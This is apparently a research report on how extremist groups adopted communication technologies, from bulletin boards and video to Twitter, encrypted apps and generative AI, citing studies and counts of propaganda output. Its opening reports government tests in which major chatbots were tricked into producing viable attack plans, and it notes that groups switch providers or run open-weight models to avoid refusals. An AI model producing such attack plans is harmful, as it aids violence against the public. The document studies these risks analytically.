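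AI companies raised a different objection, that their safeguards had improved since the period she studied. Juelich replied that even the latest models can be tricked, and that a group refused by one company can simply go to another. Her December article opens with tests by the US Government Accountability Office, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans. The tests undercut the companies' claim about safeguards, though insurgents in a camp may not get the same results as federal investigators. The age of the evidence may also lead it to understate how much these groups now gain from AI. The models of 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026, so a group with the same units may be getting more out of today's chatbots. Juelich worries most about what other groups have been doing in the meantime.

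The study has little direct evidence about those groups. It covers a single movement, which is unusually adaptable and has strong ties to the Islamic State. Juelich infers that "similar training has likely reached other affiliates", because the Islamic State spreads technical skills across its provinces and runs them as an integrated network. The Islamic State's loss of central control does not rule this out, since sending a few trainers takes much less control than directing a war, and it would be strange if the group had taught only ISWAP.

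But affiliation with a global movement does not guarantee any of this. Tricia Bacon, who had recently returned from Mogadishu, said al-Shabaab seems to be somewhat behind Boko Haram. Al-Shabaab is wary of phones and the internet because it is under heavy American air attack, and it is already busy learning drone skills from the Houthis in Yemen. Bacon added that she does not know everything the group is doing.

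The interviews make it very likely that at least one major extremist organization had made AI part of its normal work by 2024, which is enough to refute the claim that organizations use it only for propaganda. Juelich's description in HSToday, "significantly underestimated", is fair for Boko Haram and a reasonable suspicion for terrorist groups in general, but it remains unproven for the number of people they kill.

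### Points in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Juelich also thinks that most gains so far are gains in efficiency. They still part on six points:

1. How fast earlier technologies spread. Sceptics point to the cautious way terrorists choose weapons. Juelich's interviewees describe something closer to the spread of drones, where one group teaches another and the learner does not start from nothing.

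2. How much extremists use AI now. The sceptics count what they can find, mostly online and in court files. Juelich has looked inside one movement and found far more, so the question is whether Boko Haram is typical.

3. Whether AI-made propaganda persuades anyone. On this the sceptics' main opponent is CSIS, which takes seriously the idea of a chatbot that recruits people. Juelich regards automated, personalized persuasion as a real concern but does not think groups are yet doing it on the scale that the technology allows.

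4. Whether AI helps attacks. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point grants that generative AI allows research on targets and methods at a level that search engines did not. The dispute is over whether such research leads to attacks that would otherwise have failed or never happened. Plots by lone actors, who have no trainers or AI units, are a separate test.

5. What holds organizations back. If extremists use AI little because they do not need it, the low level may last. If the obstacle is a shortage of skilled users, as Boko Haram's former members said, training can remove it.

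6. Whether countermeasures work. The companies say that their safeguards refuse dangerous requests and that they can close accounts. Juelich's answer is that society is "only as strong as the weakest" provider, which means that one company's good safeguards may only send the group to a competitor.

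## How extremists adopted video and social media

Extremists have used video for more than thirty years and computer networks for more than forty, long enough to check how early they really adopted each, who led the way and what they lost by it.

In the table below, "widely available" means an ordinary customer in a rich country could buy or use the tool, and "routine" means it had become part of at least one group's normal work. The dates for routine use are rough because no one records exactly when a group moves from experimenting to regular use.

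| Tool | Widely available | Known extremist use | Routine | Who led | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin boards (far right) | 1978, to hobbyists | 1984 | mid-1980s | heads of small groups | running a computer and modem |
| Public-access television (far right) | 1970s, in US cities with cable | mid-1980s | late 1980s | one activist and his helpers | presenting, simple studio work |
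| Videotape (jihadist) | 1980s | by the early 1990s | mid-1990s | field commanders | filming, copying tapes |
| Websites and forums (far right) | mid-1990s | 1995 | late 1990s | individual founders, then members | building and moderating a site |
| Online video (jihadist) | early 2000s | by 2003 | 2004–05 | insurgent groups | filming, editing, uploading |
| Twitter (jihadist) | 2006 | 2011 | 2013–14 | organizations and supporters | almost none |

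### Bulletin boards and public-access television

By 1984 Louis Beam, an American white supremacist, was running a computer bulletin board called Aryan Nation Liberty Net. A bulletin board was a computer, often in someone's home, that other people could reach by telephone to read and leave messages. Beam's had numbers in Idaho, Texas and North Carolina. Callers found propaganda, meeting details, and the names and addresses of people the movement considered enemies, according to *Right-Wing Extremists’ Persistent Online Presence* (Conway, Scrivens and Macnair, 2019). George Dietz, who owned a far-right publishing company, and Tom Metzger, who founded the group White Aryan Resistance, each ran a board at around the same time.

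From the mid-1980s Metzger, a television repairman, also interviewed fellow racists on his own public-access television show. Cable companies in many American cities set aside public-access channels, on which residents could broadcast their own programmes for little or no money. Metzger advertised his bulletin board in his newspaper, and one of the first messages on the board told callers to watch the show.

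These men were probably early adopters because they had so few other outlets. Newspapers and broadcasters would not carry their material, and their sympathizers were few and lived thousands of miles apart. Beam was also an early advocate of "leaderless resistance", in which small cells act for a cause without taking orders. Such a movement needs a way to spread ideas without a chain of command, and a computer that anyone can dial into works quite well for that.

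There is little evidence that extremists gained much from adopting computer bulletin boards early. Few households had a modem in 1984, and nobody seems to have counted the callers. David Lowe, who investigated the boards for the Anti-Defamation League in 1985, thought they were partly meant to make the movement look modern.

### Stormfront

Don Black, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, opened the website Stormfront in 1995, when most Americans had never been online. It started as something like a magazine, with a quote of the week, a library of white nationalist texts, cartoons, a letters page and links to similar sites. It later became a forum, with sections for different countries and languages, where members wrote nearly everything.

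In 1996 Black told a newspaper that organizations had recruited through the site. He had an interest in saying so, but Conway and colleagues also describe members of violent groups approaching people on the forum to recruit them. By 2019 Stormfront had nearly 343,000 registered members and more than 13 million posts, which users wrote for free. The membership figure includes people who signed up once and never returned. Most other far-right forums stayed much smaller.

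After that, the far right was not an especially early adopter. YouTube opened in 2005, and white power bands and activists uploaded their videos there like everyone else. Their main advantage was that YouTube found viewers for them, whereas Metzger had to print a newspaper to tell people about his show. Conway and colleagues describe a study by Derek O'Callaghan and his co-authors, which found that someone who watched a far-right video in English or German was very likely to be recommended more of the same.

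In 2012, six years after Twitter began, the major American white nationalist movements had only a few thousand followers there in total. By 2016 they had just over 25,000. The researcher J. M. Berger estimated that at least 100,000 users belonged to the looser "alt-right" network on the site in 2018, though he was counting a different and broader set of people. By then the far right had used the internet for a generation. In 2019, a far-right attacker in Christchurch broadcast his killings live on Facebook.

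Broekaert and Clarke offer a partial explanation for this uneven record. They cite a comparison of the two movements, which found that violent racists tended to distrust technology companies and prefer their own tools, while Salafi-jihadists treated technology as neutral regardless of who made it. This fits the bulletin boards, Stormfront and Gab. An American activist founded Gab, a social network, in 2016 after the large platforms had banned several far-right celebrities. The explanation fits YouTube less well, since most uploaders seem to have tolerated a company they disliked because the audience was there.

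### From cassettes to online clips

Jihadists adopted video because they had wars to film. In the mid-1990s the Saudi-born commander known as Khattab had his men record their ambushes of Russian columns in Chechnya. Sympathizers copied the tapes and passed them on, and some reached mosques in western Europe. Foreign fighters in Bosnia had also filmed themselves. Camcorders were already common consumer goods, so the jihadists were not early adopters of the technology. They needed a cameraman close to the fighting, an editor and two video recorders for making copies. Distribution was slow because tapes had to travel by post or in luggage.

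Al-Qaeda's leadership regularly made videos through its own production arm, al-Sahab. In 2001 al-Sahab released a long recruitment film that celebrated the bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole. After the September 11 attacks, bin Laden's recorded statements reached the world mostly through the television station Al Jazeera, which could cut them as it liked. Over the following years, al-Sahab avoided this control by publishing directly on the internet.

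After the American invasion in 2003, insurgents in Iraq filmed roadside bombs and sniper attacks with small digital cameras and put the clips online, often within days. In May 2004 the group led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, which soon became al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, posted a video of the killing of an American, Nicholas Berg. Password-protected Arabic-language forums carried such videos to sympathizers abroad, and forum administrators told members which releases were genuine.

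The Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda led the way in using video, and al-Qaeda's central leadership did not entirely approve. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the branch's leader, Zarqawi, that more than half of their battle was taking place in the media (quoted in Milton, 2016, *Communication Breakdown*). He also asked Zarqawi to stop showing the slaughter of hostages because it would put off ordinary Muslims.

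Daniel Milton, a researcher at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, published an analysis of 14 internal media documents that US forces captured in Iraq between 2006 and 2008. They include weekly reporting requirements for photographers and a list of what the media and military branches expected from each other. The Islamic State's predecessor therefore had a media bureaucracy at least six years before the Islamic State became widely known.

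The Iraqi group's output faltered in 2007 and 2008, when the group was losing badly. *Down, but Not Out* (Milton, 2018) cites a report that it was reduced to reusing old footage and passing off other groups' attacks as its own. It recovered as American troops withdrew.

### The Islamic State's media offices

At its height the Islamic State had 36 provincial media offices, three national outlets and six central foundations, according to IEMed's *The Islamic State Brand Marketing and Communicating the New Jihadism* (2021). The provincial offices did most of the filming and photography, while the central foundations made the prestige films and foreign-language magazines.

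ISIS paid well for scarce media skills. A Moroccan cameraman who called himself Abu Hajer told Miller and Mekhennet (2015), reporters for *The Washington Post*, that the group had trained him in filming, editing and interviewing before giving him a Canon camera and a smartphone. He earned $700 a month, seven times a typical fighter's pay, plus a car and a villa with a garden. According to Hot Air's *Inside the surreal world of ISIS's propaganda machine* (2016), many of his colleagues in the media division were foreigners who had learned their trade at news channels or technology companies, and their cameras and computers arrived in regular shipments from Turkey.

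The central office closely controlled what the local bureaus released. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Milton, 2018) examines 13 internal documents that American forces captured in Afghanistan, most of which look like general instructions for every province. The central office approved releases in several stages and scored the bureaus each month. One spreadsheet evaluates 34 videos, and a related document lists the month's ten best. Staff also received advice to "avoid innovation because it is mostly the main cause of mistakes".

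That sentence makes sense even from an organization famous for innovative propaganda, because the innovation had happened years earlier. By 2015 the group was running its media more like a factory and wanted its branches to follow the template. The sceptics' picture of terrorists as bold with communication and conservative with weapons is therefore a little too simple, since this media office was also conservative once it had found a method that worked.

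The researcher Charlie Winter collected everything that Islamic State's official outlets published between 17 July and 15 August 2015, the Islamic month of Shawwal. Winter (2015), in *Documenting the Virtual 'Caliphate'*, counted 1,146 separate items, or about 38 a day. His later study counted 892 for the same month because it left out claims of responsibility for attacks, which the group also repeated in its bulletins.

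### What fell and what survived

Milton counted the group's official videos, photo reports and single photographs, and found that monthly output fell 94%, from 754 in August 2015 to 44 in June 2018. His count leaves out Amaq, the group's news agency, but Amaq's videos followed almost the same curve in the period for which he had data on both.

There were several causes. The Islamic State lost its cities, its money and its supply of foreign recruits, and technology companies were removing its material. From July 2015 it also announced the deaths of 100 of its media workers, 20 of them in the first three months of 2016. The anti-Islamic State coalition did target media staff, but Milton cautions that some of the 100 had probably been filming at the front or fighting there.

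Islamic State recovered part of its output more than once. Winter and Ingram (2018), in *Terror, Online and Off*, found that its output more than halved in October 2017, as the group was losing Raqqa and other Syrian towns, and kept falling until the end of the year. They suspect that the central media office had to move. During the slump, the group still released an hour-long film, the second in its *Flames of War* series. In January 2018, output rose by 68%.

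Winter then repeated his original exercise. Winter (2019), in *Daesh Propaganda, Before and After Its Collapse*, collected the same Islamic month four years later, in May and June 2019, just after the group had lost its last territory. (Daesh is an Arabic acronym for the Islamic State.) He found 127 items where there had been 892. He published the breakdown by format mostly as percentages, and turning them back into approximate numbers gives this:

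| Format | Summer 2015 | Summer 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-essays | 696 | 19 | −97% |
| Videos | 62 | 9 | −86% |
| Written items | 98 | 70 | −29% |
| Audio | 36 | 29 | −19% |
| Total | 892 | 127 | −86% |

Photo-essays declined most, although they are cheaper to make than videos. Texts and radio-style bulletins, which someone can produce at a desk anywhere, declined less. So in 2019 the group mainly lacked people with cameras in places worth photographing. More than half of the 2015 material had shown civilian life under the group's rule, such as farming, schools, courts and festivals. By 2019 there was no such life to show, and the closest thing in the later collection was a handful of photo-essays of fighters celebrating a religious holiday together.

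Winter adds that the group may also have wanted fewer pictures. It had returned to covert insurgency, and a photograph can reveal a location or a face even after careful editing. This makes the figures harder to interpret, because some of the decline may have been deliberate. The point about formats still holds, since a group will write more and film less whether it is hiding or has lost its cameramen.

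Counts of media releases also give an incomplete picture of propaganda and its effects. Winter and Ingram interviewed people in Marawi, a Philippine city that Islamic State affiliates held for several months in 2017, and heard mostly about pamphlets, threatening letters and house visits. Milton points out that people inspired by Islamic State kept carrying out attacks while its media production collapsed. The group was already famous by then, and he finds no clear answer to whether it needed several hundred new releases a month to remain so.

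### The Islamic State on Twitter

Jihadist organizations were not early adopters of Twitter, which opened in 2006. Al-Shabaab's press office was tweeting in English by the end of 2011, and large numbers of jihadists joined from about 2013.

*The ISIS Twitter Census* (Berger and Morgan, 2015) is the best-known attempt to count the Islamic State's supporters on Twitter. Berger and Morgan began with 454 accounts that they had checked and judged to be clear supporters, then collected every account that those 454 followed, 49,379 in total. They used the accounts that supporters followed, rather than supporters' followers, because journalists, spies and researchers often follow jihadists, but jihadists seldom follow them back.

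Next they removed accounts run mainly by software and accounts with more than 50,000 followers, which turned out to be unrelated to the group. That left 43,538 accounts. They ranked these by how tightly each was tied into the network and checked samples by hand to test the ranking. They estimated that about 93% of the top 20,000 were real supporters.

Berger and Morgan concluded that Islamic State supporters had used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts between September and December 2014. About 30,000 of these were in the set they had examined closely, and they estimated another 16,000 from partial data on 1.9 million more accounts. The upper limit is much less certain, as the report's summary gives 70,000 and its main text 90,000. Berger and Morgan thought the true number was nearer the low end.

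The figure of 46,000 is for accounts, and some people had several. The accounts did not all exist at the same time, because Twitter was closing some while supporters opened others. But the estimate also leaves out supporters who hid their views well. Twitter then had 284 million monthly users, so the estimate amounts to roughly one account for every 6,000 users.

Account creation dates suggest that the number of supporters on Twitter grew very fast. Of the 20,000 accounts, 2,380 were opened in 2012, 4,378 in 2013 and 11,902 in 2014. These figures exaggerate the growth because many of the people opening accounts were returning supporters. In September 2014 alone, when Twitter began closing accounts in large numbers over videos of beheaded hostages, supporters opened 3,388. Even allowing for replacement accounts, supporters were joining far faster than the general public, whose numbers on Twitter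 grew by about 20% that year.

Berger and Morgan attribute much of Islamic State's success on Twitter to between 500 and 2,000 very active accounts, which posted in short, intense bursts to get a topic into the site's trends and reach people outside the network. The group's strategy documents called these users the *mujtahidun*, or industrious ones. For part of 2014, thousands of supporters also let an app post on their behalf, until Twitter shut it down in June. The typical supporter had only 177 followers and tweeted a few times a day.

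It is hard to say whether the organization or its supporters led. Official media staff uploaded the films and posted the first links, often from small accounts that attracted little notice, and volunteers spread them. The leaders could guide these supporters in general but had trouble getting them to follow specific orders. In December 2014 the group told its members to switch off location on their phones within a month or lose the phones. In a new sample that Berger and Morgan took in early January, most users seemed to be ignoring the instruction.

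CSIS attributes much of the Islamic State's online success to its younger members, who had grown up with these tools. That is plausible for Twitter, but youth does not explain the far right's early start, because Beam, Dietz and Metzger were in or near middle age when they set up their bulletin boards.

### Which costs generative AI lowers

Extremists adopted a tool early when it solved a problem they already had. American white supremacists needed to find one another, so they used bulletin boards years before the public had any reason to. Jihadists needed to show distant sympathizers that they were fighting, and sometimes winning, so they made videos. Neither movement joined Twitter quickly, because it offered them little until enough other people were using it. On this record, the sceptics are right that extremists adopt communication technology quickly, but only in a loose sense. The gap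 between a tool's arrival and its routine use ranged from a few years for websites and online clips to a decade or more for videotape and public-access television.

Sympathizers were making pictures with generative AI in 2023, about a year after good image generators reached the public. That was faster than the adoption of Twitter and about as fast as any adoption in the table. But early use proves little, as the bulletin boards show, and new tools had become much easier to try. Making an AI picture takes only a phone, while Beam had to buy a computer and keep it running.

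Whether organizations or their supporters adopt a tool first also seems to depend on its cost. Professional film required salaries, equipment and safe places to edit, so organizations led, and al-Sahab and the Islamic State's media foundations set a standard that supporters could only imitate. Posting on Twitter was free, and supporters did most of the work there. Broekaert and Clarke's pattern, in which supporters try a tool before the organization endorses it, therefore fits cheap tools better than expensive ones. Generative AI has made several expensive jobs cheap, which helps explain why supporters used it for propaganda before organizations did.

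The biggest change in distribution happened before AI. Khattab's tapes had to be carried across borders, but by 2014 a supporter could send a film around the world from home. Generative AI can't make distribution much cheaper, because uploading was already close to free. It may help a group flood a platform with variations of the same message, but the main obstacles were companies that delete the material and people who aren't interested in it.

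Production stayed expensive for much longer, and AI clearly helps with it. CSIS lists printing presses, translators and dedicated media teams among the things extremist publishers used to need. A language model can now draft and translate, and other models can supply a narrator's voice, a presenter's face, illustrations and music. The Islamic State once recruited foreigners with television experience to do these jobs. The group closed its foreign-language magazine, *Rumiyah*, in late 2017, and Milton mentions the argument that it preferred to stop rather than publish something worse. A few people with today's tools could probably have kept the magazine going.

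AI also makes a media office harder to destroy. Police cannot identify a group member from a synthetic presenter's face, and a generated illustration does not reveal a real location. If three people can do the work of thirty, an air force has far fewer people to target, and losing one matters less if software does most of the skilled work.

In 2019, though, the Islamic State most lacked something real to film. Its photographs of markets and courtrooms mattered because they were evidence that a state existed. An AI picture of a busy market in Raqqa is not evidence of one, at least to anyone who knows how it was made. Supporters may still enjoy it, as they enjoyed drawings of horsemen carrying the group's flag. But AI helps most with written and spoken formats, which survived the group's collapse best without AI.

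## How extremists adopted encryption

Extremists used video and social media to reach strangers, but they used encryption to communicate in secret. Encryption scrambles a message or file so that only someone with the right key can read it, which lets members of a group in hiding talk without the police reading their messages.

### What it gives and what it costs

Older chat services encrypted messages only as far as the company's own computers, so the company could read them and the police could get them with a court order. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient have the keys, so the company cannot read the messages, but it still knows who wrote to whom. Graham (2016), in *How Terrorists Use Encryption*, cites reports that the United States used such records to choose drone targets. He thinks terrorists worry about these records at least as much as about the messages themselves.

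Encryption appeals to extremist organizations because someone in Syria can instruct someone in France without either of them travelling. But the tools take work, and people make mistakes with them. Rajib Karim, who worked in a British Airways call centre, plotted attacks on aviation in 2009 and 2010 with Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. Police called Karim's layered encryption the most sophisticated they had seen in a British terrorism case. But he had left the file that unlocked it on his computer, and after several months police were reading his messages. Reda Hame, a French recruit whom the Islamic State trained in Raqqa in 2015, learned an unusual encryption method but forgot the passwords and the names of the websites he was supposed to use.

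Teaching people to use an encryption program is easier than teaching them to trust it, because few can check for themselves whether it does what its maker promises. In April 2016 the Islamic State's French-language magazine published a 15-page guide to secure communication, which included instructions for a well-known anonymity service. The magazine also warned that American intelligence could probably break that service.

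### Programs of their own

In the years after September 11, American intercepts helped stop several al-Qaeda plots, including the 2006 plan to blow up transatlantic airliners. The press reported these successes widely, and al-Qaeda concluded that it needed to protect its messages. In early 2007 its supporters released an encryption program called Mujahideen Secrets. Awlaki used it to write to followers in the West, and in 2010 al-Qaeda's English-language magazine *Inspire* printed a four-page tutorial.

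The program was less home-made than its name suggested. Its developers took published encryption code that other people had written and gave it a friendlier interface. Graham thinks writing working encryption from scratch would have been too difficult for them.

More programs followed in 2013, according to a timeline in Recorded Future's *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 1* (2014). The group behind Mujahideen Secrets released an add-on for chat services in February and a program for mobile phones in September. The Islamic State, which was then breaking away from al-Qaeda, released its own program in November, and another al-Qaeda technical committee released one in December.

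Using such a program was risky in itself. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues in *The Security of al Qaeda Encryption Software* that it marked its user as someone worth hacking, and guesses that the National Security Agency (NSA) simply attacked the users' computers. Someone also circulated copies of Mujahideen Secrets that contained spyware, and jihadist media groups warned their readers about them, according to Techdirt's *New Study Says There's No Evidence That Terrorists Changed How They Communicate* (2014).

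### The Snowden debate

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had given them. American officials soon said that he had taught terrorists how to hide.

Recorded Future, which analyses material on the web, offered the best-known evidence for this. It found that three organizations released three major new encryption tools within months of the Snowden leaks. A second analysis found that al-Qaeda had rebuilt its old software around stronger public code. The company's chief executive, Christopher Ahlberg, called this "as close to proof that you can get" in GBH's *Big Data Firm Says It Can Link Snowden Data* (2014).

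A rival firm, Flashpoint, searched the jihadist forums it monitored for the Arabic word for encryption. It found 198 mentions, of which 156 came between May 2012 and May 2013 and only 42 after the leaks began (Turton, *Study finds no increase in jihadists' use of encryption since Snowden leaks*). Flashpoint concluded that the leaks had probably just confirmed what these users already suspected. The Intercept, which had itself published many of Snowden's documents, argued in *Snowden's Leaks Didn't Help Terrorists* (2014) that the study showed the officials' claims were baseless.

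Neither firm measured whether jihadists encrypted more of their messages. Recorded Future counted software releases, and some of these have another good explanation, since a group that had just fallen out with al-Qaeda would be unlikely to keep using al-Qaeda's software. Flashpoint counted mentions and found only 198 in over two years. Jihadists were also moving from forums to Twitter in large numbers in 2013, so discussion of almost any topic might have declined on the forums.

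Some extremists noticed the Snowden leaks. According to HSToday, a senior member of a leading forum warned others in August 2013 not to use Gmail because, he said, Google was part of the NSA. Brantly and al-`Ubaydi (2015) read more than 40 forum conversations about digital security for *Extremist Forums Provide Digital OpSec Training* and found that leaked documents prompted some of them.

Snowden's leaks probably made jihadists more suspicious and may have prompted a few programmers to work faster. Their larger effect may have come through technology companies. Valens Global, a security consultancy, describes a boom in end-to-end encryption after the leaks, as companies built it into products for ordinary customers. By 2016 jihadists could use it without installing software written by other jihadists.

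### The move to Telegram

Telegram, a messaging app launched in August 2013, became the Islamic State's main online meeting place in 2015 and 2016. Twitter and Facebook were closing supporters' accounts, and Telegram had just added channels, which let one person broadcast to any number of subscribers.

In *Encrypted Extremism*, Clifford and Powell (2019) studied 636 Telegram channels and groups that supported the Islamic State and contained at least some English. Their team at George Washington University collected the sample between June 2017 and October 2018 by following invitation links from one channel to the next. About 88% were channels. A little over half of the sample just passed on propaganda of every kind, and another 15% existed to share instructions on topics from explosives to computer security.

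Encryption explains less of Telegram's appeal to supporters than the usual account suggests. At the time, Telegram used end-to-end encryption only for one-to-one "secret chats" and calls, so none of the 636 channels and groups in the sample had it. Clifford and Powell point out that cryptographers had widely criticized the app's encryption. They add that it is unclear whether users who thought Telegram was secure were relying on its encryption or on the company's promise to give governments no data. Supporters also liked being able to share whole films, and they liked Telegram's policy on removals. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, Telegram deleted about 80 public Islamic State channels but left private ones alone, and 70% of the sample was private.

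Privacy also cut supporters off from the people they wanted to win over. One early channel complained that hardly anyone entered except supporters "who already know the truth", and told its readers that the real work was on Twitter and Facebook. Supporters therefore kept 30% of the sample public and continued to post links to ordinary websites, which exposed them again. Telegram remained their base until it removed a large part of the network in 2019.

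The far right moved to encrypted apps later. Neo-Nazi channels multiplied on Telegram in 2019, after the Christchurch attack had led larger platforms to act against them, and the loose network they formed became known as Terrorgram. A man who killed two people outside a gay bar in Bratislava in 2022 thanked Terrorgram in his manifesto. The Base interviewed recruits in group calls on another encrypted app, but an undercover FBI agent still joined its cell in Georgia. Broekaert and Clarke observe that violent racists distrust technology companies, which would suggest that they'd build more of their own tools than they did. Telegram may have been easier for them to accept because its founder had quarrelled with the Russian government and refused to cooperate with other governments.

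### How widely and how well

Brantly and al-`Ubaydi found an informal help desk on the jihadist forums. Members asked basic questions about popular apps, and a few knowledgeable users answered them, often with illustrated manuals. They collected 24 manuals in Arabic. They saw growing awareness of surveillance among members, but only a few could hide their online activity.

Extremists who knew about encryption did not always make a habit of using it. The Fletcher Forum's *#Tech4Terror vs. #Tech4Good* argues that most extremists, like most office workers, fail to use encryption properly because it is inconvenient.

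The best numbers come from Joe Whittaker's *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, which describes a database of 231 people who acted for the Islamic State in the United States between 2012 and 2019. About 92% had used the internet in their plots and 108 had used Facebook, but only around 20% had used end-to-end encryption. Encryption use was clearly higher in 2019, but Whittaker found no sign of the mass migration to encryption around 2016 that other researchers had described.

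People who used encryption were also no more likely to succeed, which Whittaker defined as carrying out an attack or reaching Islamic State territory. He suggests this is partly because supporters invited undercover agents into the encrypted chats.

Both findings need some caution. Whittaker's coders treated a behaviour as absent if no source mentioned it, so 20% is a minimum. The files also have the least information on people who reached Syria and never faced an American court. If some of those people used encryption and left no trace, the database would miss successful cases it was meant to capture.

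### Remote planners

The Islamic State's most dangerous use of encrypted apps was to guide attackers from a distance. Members abroad, known as remote planners, virtual planners or virtual entrepreneurs, looked for sympathizers on Twitter or Facebook and moved the conversation to an encrypted app. There they suggested targets, gave technical advice and kept up morale.

About a dozen English-speaking members in Raqqa did this work for the United States and Britain. The best known was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker. When Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio, wanted to travel to Syria, Hussain steered him towards killing an American soldier at home instead. In May 2015, two gunmen attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas. That morning, Hussain and one of the gunmen had exchanged 109 encrypted messages that the FBI could not read.

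Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes counted the American plots from court files and interviews in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*. They also give a figure for France, and Clifford and Powell cite a count for Western Europe.

| Place and period | Plots or attacks | Involving remote planners | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, March 2014 to March 2017 | 38 | at least 8 (21%) | any digital contact with a planner |
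| Western Europe, 2014 to 2016 | 38 | 19 (50%) | attacks that planners directed |
| France, 2016 | 17, all foiled | more than half | plots attributed to one planner, Rachid Kassim |

The American count uses the loosest criteria and still gives the lowest share, so the real gap between the United States and Europe was probably wider than 21% versus 50%. Six of the eight American cases occurred in 2015.

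Valens Global believes that planners made the "bungling wannabes" of earlier years more dangerous. This is easier to believe for Europe than for the United States, where the FBI repeatedly infiltrated planners' networks. One planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, encouraged a New York man to attack on New Year's Eve 2015, but all three of the man's accomplices were working for the FBI. Al-Sudani later introduced a supporter in Virginia to another of his American contacts, who was an FBI informant. Encryption hid al-Sudani's messages from outsiders but did not protect them from recipients who worked for the FBI.

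The method was not entirely new, since Awlaki had guided Karim in much the same way through encrypted messages. In *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016) found that more terrorists were receiving instructions online than before, but tactics and networks had changed less than most people assumed.

There were few planners, and their absence was noticeable once they were gone. A drone strike killed Hussain in August 2015, and British agents had reportedly found him through his messaging app. Al-Sudani died in April 2016. By 2025, Europol saw little evidence that the Islamic State had instructed the lone jihadists who attacked in the EU. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over some of the planners' work.

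### Hosted chatbots and open-weight models

Jihadists relied on their own encryption programs for about six years, then mostly gave them up when ordinary apps became good, free and easy to use. Graham thought distrust was the main thing holding terrorists back from commercial tools. Distrust made them hesitate and argue, but they kept using the apps.

Generative AI has followed a similar course so far. Extremists have not built large language models of their own. Broekaert and Clarke report that a pro-Islamic State technology outlet was already publishing security advice for people who wanted to use ChatGPT in August 2023. ISKP's magazine later cautiously endorsed a commercial chatbot whose maker says it collects no personal identifiers. Supporters who follow that advice rely on a company's promise about data, as some Telegram users may have done. Boko Haram's units went further and used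 hosted models from at least six companies, despite the risk that any of those companies could see their questions.

Open-weight models resemble the public code inside Mujahideen Secrets. In both cases, outsiders do the difficult work and publish it, and a sympathizer with modest skills adapts it. Publication is also hard to reverse. *Banning Encryption to Stop Terrorists* (Brantly, 2017) found more than 180 messaging apps in a basic search, 31 of them with code that anyone could copy or change, so a law against encryption in the popular apps would have left plenty of others.

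The comparison between encrypted messaging and generative AI fails in one important way, because a hosted chatbot normally exposes its users' questions to its provider. Messaging companies could offer end-to-end encryption because they can carry a message without reading it, whereas a chatbot has to process a question to answer it. The most convenient messaging tool eventually became the most private one too, so extremists no longer had to choose between convenience and privacy, as they still do with AI.

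Running an AI model at home also involves more compromise than using a free encryption app did. Graham notes that consumer encryption is no weaker than the military kind, so people who used free apps lost no security. A model run at home usually gives worse answers than a hosted one. Its user also has to trust the developer, because nobody can yet check a model's weights for hidden flaws the way experts can check published encryption code.

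Other differences make open-weight models easier to adopt. A chatbot needs only one user, while an encrypted messaging app is useless until the other person installs it, which was an obstacle for a planner with a nervous recruit. Messaging apps also carry any message, but a hosted chatbot may refuse a request, and its provider may close the user's account. This gives extremists a reason to leave hosted models that they never had with messaging apps.

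If encryption is a guide, most extremists will keep using whichever chatbot is popular and free, and a careful minority will run their own models. That minority could grow faster than it did with encryption if hosted models refuse more requests and the models people can run at home keep improving. Islamic State supporters left Twitter for Telegram because Twitter had closed their accounts, not because they had become better at security.

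## How much generative AI jihadist and far-right groups use in propaganda

AI-made propaganda is easy to find and now exists in almost every format that extremists use, but it still seems to be a small share of what they publish. The best figure for far-right accounts, from Britain in early 2025, is between 1% and 2%. Nobody seems to have calculated one for jihadists.

Most jihadist AI propaganda comes from supporters, while much far-right AI propaganda comes from legal political parties or from people who post it for money.

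### Pictures by Islamic State supporters

Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist material, archived more than 5,000 AI-made items in 2023, mostly from jihadist and far-right sources, according to DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists*. The organization called this a small fraction of the extremist content it identifies each year. Baele's examples from that period include fake neo-Nazi pictures on Telegram, al-Qaeda posters and synthetic nasheeds, the chants that jihadists use as soundtracks.

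Criezis (2024), in *AI Caliphate*, collected 286 pictures that Islamic State supporters had made or improved with AI. She kept seeing the same cartoons of masked fighters on different Instagram accounts and traced them to one person, who confirmed to commenters that the pictures were original and partly AI-made. That person's accounts on four platforms supplied 215 of the 286 pictures. The total may include some pictures more than once, because the person posted different versions on different sites. About 36 of the other 71 pictures did not openly support the Islamic State.

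The favourite style was cartoon or anime. The group's flag appeared in 45% of the pictures, executions in 44% and terrorist attacks in 33%. The maker combined AI with drawing and photo editing, and polled people on which styles they liked. After some followers objected to images of people on religious grounds, the maker switched mostly to pictures of the flag.

Supporters made all of this media, and one enthusiast made most of it. Without that person's work, Criezis would have had 71 pictures. Her data are good evidence of how much one dedicated sympathizer can produce, but they do not show how many were making this kind of media.

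### Newsreaders, subtitles and voices

After gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall in Moscow in March 2024, a video bulletin with AI-generated presenters appeared on the Islamic State supporters' own chat server. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) treats this as the first widespread use of AI among the group's followers online. On 17 May ISKP used an AI-made bulletin to claim an attack in the Afghan province of Bamiyan, and another video later that month announced a bombing in Kandahar.

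Researchers disagree about who made the Moscow bulletin. Wells attributes both the March and May bulletins to ISKP, while others attribute the first to supporters. Supporters seem the more likely source, given where the video surfaced and the argument it started among them. The Bamiyan bulletin is more likely to be official, because ISKP used it to claim responsibility. Bolpagni also says that ISKP issued AI-powered courses to train propagandists in 2023, so the branch was interested in AI before any of these videos appeared. But it did not keep making the videos, so the newsreaders were an official trial that did not lead to adoption.

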